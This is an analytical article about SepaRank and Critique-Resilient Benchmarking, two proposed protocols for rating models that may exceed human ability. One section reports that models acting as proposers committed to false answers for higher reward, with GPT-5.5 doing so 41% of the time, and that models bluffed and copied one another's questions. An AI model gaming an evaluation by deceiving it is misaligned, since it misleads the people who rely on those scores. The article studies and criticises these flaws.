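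The top four models finished close together, followed by Llama 4 Maverick, Phi 4 and GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 last. Ratings based on some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the others, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common result.

Marro and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores in three mathematics contests. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and averages 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.85 for AIME, 0.83 for BRUMO and 0.82 for HMMT.

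These correlations show that the protocol can tell strong models from weak ones, but provide little evidence that it can rank the strong ones. In every contest, the four strong models scored above 80% and the four weak ones below 30%. A test that put the strong models above the weak ones, but ordered each group at random, would have an average correlation of 0.76. If it also put GPT-3.5 last, its average correlation with AIME would be 0.83. The contests couldn't rank the strong models well either, since three of the four scored about 95% on AIME.

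Marro and colleagues couldn't test whether people can judge superhuman models, so they tested whether weak models can judge strong ones. They replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. Even GPT-3.5 consistently agreed with the human adjudicators, and the ranking of answerers changed little whichever model judged (its correlation with the original was at least 0.98).

The agreement on individual claims is encouraging, although the people could consult language models, so their verdicts weren't fully independent. The stable ranking is weaker evidence because it could hardly have changed. People settled 44 disputes about replies, which account for only 2.3% of the results, and the other 17 claims they judged only determined which questions counted.

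The experiment's questions were also well within human ability. The published samples look like graduate exercises, such as finding the singular points and genus of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴. GPT-5.4, which supplied the reference verdicts, judged nearly all of the best model's answers correct. A conventional benchmark would have worked for questions like these, and they were too easy to separate the strongest models.

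### Measuring a model by how well it separates others

Since a question can't rank models that all solve it or all fail it, Han and colleagues propose measuring a model's intelligence partly by how well it can write questions that separate other models. They call this *adversarial psychometrics*, after psychometrics, the study of measuring mental abilities.

The idea comes partly from Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single underlying factor, which he called general intelligence, or *g*. Han and colleagues expect skill at writing tests that separate models to correlate with *g* too, because the writer has to understand what some models can do that others can't.

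In each round of SepaRank:

1. One model, the *proposer*, writes a yes/no question and commits to an answer.
2. A panel of other models, the *solvers*, each give a probability that the committed answer is yes.
3. The proposer earns more the further apart those probabilities are.
4. Each solver receives a Brier score for its probability, with the committed answer as the outcome.

*Measuring intelligence beyond human*, an unofficial summary of the paper, gives the proposer's reward as four times the variance. For *m* solvers with probabilities *p*ᵢ and a mean of *p̄*, that is

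reward = (4/*m*) × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²

The factor of four makes the highest possible reward 1. With four solvers, some possible results are:

| Probabilities | Mean | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, each probability is 0.5 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.25, and multiplying by four gives 1. If the proposer committed to yes, the first two solvers get a perfect Brier score of 0 and the other two get the worst possible score, 1.

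The proposer's reward doesn't depend on the right answer or on whether the proposer knows it. A weak model could therefore write a useful question for stronger ones, which avoids part of *Ask-E*'s objection. But the solvers' scores do depend on the answer the proposer committed to, so the proposer's mistakes still affect those scores.

### "What number am I thinking of?"

A simpler test would have two models take turns asking each other questions and score a point for each one the opponent can't answer. In their post about the paper, *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, Han and colleagues explain that a model could cheat by asking "What number am I thinking of?", or by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. Neither question shows that the model asking it is more intelligent.

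The post describes two other 2026 projects in which models duel. In *The Token Games*, by Henniger and Poesia, models set each other logic puzzles that a program can check, and the results become Elo ratings. In *MathDuels*, by Xu, Jin, Arya and Naik, models both write and solve mathematics problems, and the answers are verified independently. Han and colleagues object that limiting a test to checkable questions leaves out much open-ended reasoning.

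SepaRank deals with secret numbers differently. Suppose the proposer asks, "Am I thinking of an even number?" The solvers have no information, so to them the committed answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A solver gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the probability it believes, so every solver should answer 0.5, and the proposer then earns nothing. The same goes for a yes/no question about the factors of a number that none of the solvers can factor.

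Critique-Resilient Benchmarking doesn't have this protection. A benchmarker could ask for the factors of a huge number and give the right ones, so its question would pass the filter. Every answerer would fail the question, which would raise the benchmarker's rating but have little effect on the ranking of answerers.

SepaRank's protection depends on solvers recognising when they can't determine the answer, and some models are bad at this. GPT-4o-mini favoured the wrong answer 40% of the time and still expressed confidence. Its average Brier score was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always answering 0.5. If one solver on a panel of five answers 0.9 to the secret-number question and the others answer 0.5, the proposer receives 0.10. That is slightly more than the average of 0.086 that Claude Opus 4.8 received for questions in the form of programs, according to the unofficial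 summary.

Han and colleagues' protocol increasingly chooses the more successful models as solvers. That should make overconfident solvers rarer. It also encourages proposers to look for differences between the strongest models, since there is less to gain from questions that only confuse the weak ones.

A proposer can also enlarge a small difference in confidence between solvers by combining questions. Suppose one solver is 99% sure of each of 50 independent facts, and another is 95% sure. If the proposer asks whether all 50 are true, the first should answer 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and the second 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. No model tried this in the experiment by Han and colleagues, who call it a potential failure but add that it may be a legitimate way to write a harder question.

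### Eleven models play SepaRank

Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five providers in two kinds of game. In one, a model acting as proposer wrote an ordinary question, such as whether France shares a land border with Brazil (it does, through French Guiana). In the other, the proposer wrote a Python program that returns 0 or 1, and the solvers had to predict the result without running it. The models played ten games of each kind, with 20 rounds per game. In each round, every model wrote one question for five solvers, for a total of 2,200 questions of each kind.

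One of GPT-5.5's programs, described in the unofficial summary, used the value NaN ("not a number"). In Python, NaN is not equal to itself, so if `x` is NaN, `x == x` is false. But comparing two lists that contain the same NaN, as in `[x] == [x]`, gives true, because Python treats list items as equal if they are the same object. A solver that knows only that NaN is not equal to itself will give the wrong answer.

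A model's score for a round is the average of its proposer and solver results, once both are on the same scale. Over the 20 rounds of the program games, GPT-5.5 scored a total of 12.9 points, GPT-5.4 9.7, third-placed Qwen 3.7-Max 3.3 and last-placed GPT-4o-mini −6.9. The ordinary questions gave noisier results and couldn't separate the top two models, but their ranking was similar to the one from the program games, with a correlation of 0.93.

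SepaRank scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average scores on existing benchmarks. With only 11 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.98. The models also ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, a difference in ability that almost any reasonable test would show. Correlations with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.61 for GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics, to 0.95 for Winogrande, an older test of common sense.

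Han and colleagues also used the models' benchmark results to calculate *g* for each model. Scores from a version of SepaRank that let models reason before answering correlated with *g* at 0.95. This supports the researchers' prediction, but scores from MMLU-Pro, a conventional multiple-choice exam, also correlated with *g* at 0.95.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the third-best solver in the program games but came only fifth overall because its programs were too easy to understand. It put comments in 92% of them, and in 70% it explained the computation step by step. Such explanations are usually welcome in code, and they would probably help in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, where a model loses if its answer is too obscure to check.

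### False answers earn more

SepaRank compares solvers' probabilities with the answer that the proposer committed to, even if that answer is false. In the program games, Han and colleagues could run the programs to check whether proposers were honest. The committed answer was correct 87% of the time, but proposals with a false answer earned 2.4 times as much as honest ones. GPT-5.5, which won, was also the least honest, committing to a false answer 41% of the time, according to the unofficial summary.

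Suppose the proposer writes a program that obviously returns 1. If all five solvers trust the proposer, they answer 1 and the proposer earns nothing. If three of them suspect a lie and answer 0.5, the proposer earns 0.24, although all five understand the program equally well.

Solvers can protect themselves by predicting what the proposer will do. In the version with reasoning, the models had pseudonyms and could see who had written each question. One called Erin had asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to no. Qwen 3.7-Max then decided to answer 0.5 to Erin's next question, since that would limit its Brier score to 0.25 whatever Erin had chosen. Another, called Dave, repeatedly asked whether the current year was 2025 and committed to yes. It had also done this for 2026. Kimi K2.7 noticed the pattern and answered 1. Both responses were sensible, but we can't tell from them whether these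 models can do arithmetic or know the date.

Some questions had no single right answer. One asked whether the solver's own pseudonym was among five listed names, so honest solvers disagreed because they had different names. Another asked whether exactly one of two statements was true: that 2 + 2 = 5, and that Erin had committed to "no" on this question. Whichever answer Erin commits to is wrong. If she commits to "no", only the second statement is true, so the right answer is yes. If she commits to "yes", both statements are false, so the right answer is no. The protocol allows such questions because it doesn't require them to have an objective answer.

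Han and colleagues report these results openly. They also argue that separating models requires understanding their intentions as well as their abilities, so they may regard some of this as part of intelligence. Bluffing is a real skill, but someone who wants to know whether a model is good at mathematics won't want it to affect the score. In the program games, the obvious solution is to compare the solvers' answers with what the program returns. That would bring back a checkable right answer, which most open-ended questions don't have.

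Models also copied one another's questions, because a question that divides one panel will probably divide the next. According to the unofficial summary, the share of duplicates among ordinary questions rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

### Wrong answers that survive

An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, especially if the critic was weak. In the Critique-Resilient experiment, every model could criticise the answer given by the model that wrote the question, but only the question-writer criticised the other models' replies. The four weakest models wrote 95 of the 271 questions that passed the filter, so over a third of the replies faced only a weak critic.

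Weak models may still be good critics. GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of the critiques by GPT-3.5, the model with the fewest correct answers. But if that figure includes replies that GPT-3.5 simply accepted, it could be high partly because stronger models are usually right.

An answer can also stand when the judges know it is wrong. If a critic says a proof is circular, but the real problem is a missing case, the critique fails and the answerer wins. This rule discourages critics from guessing, but it also rewards some wrong answers.

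Marro and colleagues looked for surviving mistakes by comparing different models' answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 judged that 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers, or 4.2%, contradicted each other. The rate was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of strong models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer mistakes will survive as models improve. They may be right, but the strong models made few mistakes on these questions in the first place. Like other consistency checks, this one misses a mistake when both models make it.

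They accept that surviving criticism doesn't prove an answer right, but reply that ordinary benchmarks are imperfect too. Their protocol at least makes its weakness explicit, and researchers can rerun it on the same questions when stronger critics become available. This is an advantage over an expert exam, where researchers have to find specialists to correct the answer key. But a new critic will help only if it can detect errors the old ones missed.

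Mistakes that all the models share are harder to deal with. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a correct answer can lose if the critic and all the judges have the same misconception. Since the judges agree, no person sees the dispute. People could look for such cases by reviewing a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

SepaRank has no separate judge and scores solvers against the proposer's committed answer, so a shared mistake can penalise the only model that answers correctly. Suppose the correct answer to a question is no, but the proposer commits to yes. Four of the five solvers make the same mistake, answer 1, and get perfect Brier scores. The fifth correctly answers 0 and gets the worst possible score.

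### Ratings without an absolute level

The ratings from both protocols are only relative, like chess ratings. Marro and colleagues set the average answerer strength to zero, and SepaRank compares each model with the others in every round. GPT-5.5's total of 12.9 means it was about 0.65 standard deviations above the average each round, but the total doesn't measure what the model can do.

Han and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an absolute scale needs an examiner who knows which tasks are both hard and checkable, and that perhaps nobody will know this once models are better than people. Researchers could still track progress by keeping older models in the pool, as chess programmers do. They could also use a variant that Han and colleagues suggest, in which two proposers compete to divide the same kind of panel and receive Elo-style ratings, so that adding a new model doesn't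 require repeating every game.

But a rating can't show whether a model can do a particular job or whether it has become dangerous. And if one model is far ahead of the rest, ratings may show only that it is better, not by how much. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, this happens when no other model can write a question that the leader fails and also answer it correctly.

*Artificiality's First Exam* tries to keep an absolute scale by using information theory to estimate how hard a task is before any person or system has solved it. On a scale with a true zero, one can say that a task is twice as hard as another, which Elo ratings don't allow. But it takes separate evidence to show that the calculated difficulty corresponds to something people care about.

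### Using old tests to check new ones

Both groups compared their results with supervised benchmarks, which they expect to stop working. This is a reasonable first step, since a new test that ranked GPT-3.5 above GPT-5.2 would be hard to take seriously. But agreement with the old tests can't show that the new ones will work once the old ones fail.

When chess programs began to win with moves that grandmasters wouldn't have chosen, people could trust the results over the grandmasters' judgment, because the rules define winning. No similar rules define intelligence. If SepaRank and an expert exam ranked two future models differently, the exam's answer key might be wrong, or one model might just be better at bluffing.

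Besides making the comparison with contests, Marro and colleagues showed that their ratings predicted results on unseen questions, and they ran an experiment with weak judges that imitated the situation they are worried about. The predictions show that the ratings are consistent, but a consistent test can still measure the wrong thing. Han and colleagues made agreement with existing benchmarks one of their three design goals. They call their results preliminary and say larger experiments are needed.

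A stronger test would use questions whose answers come from an independent source. Models could play SepaRank with questions about future events, and researchers could later compare the ratings with what happened. Researchers could also apply Critique-Resilient Benchmarking to theorems, formalise the proofs that survive critique, and count how many a program such as Lean accepts. These questions could be too hard for people, unlike the sample questions published for either method.
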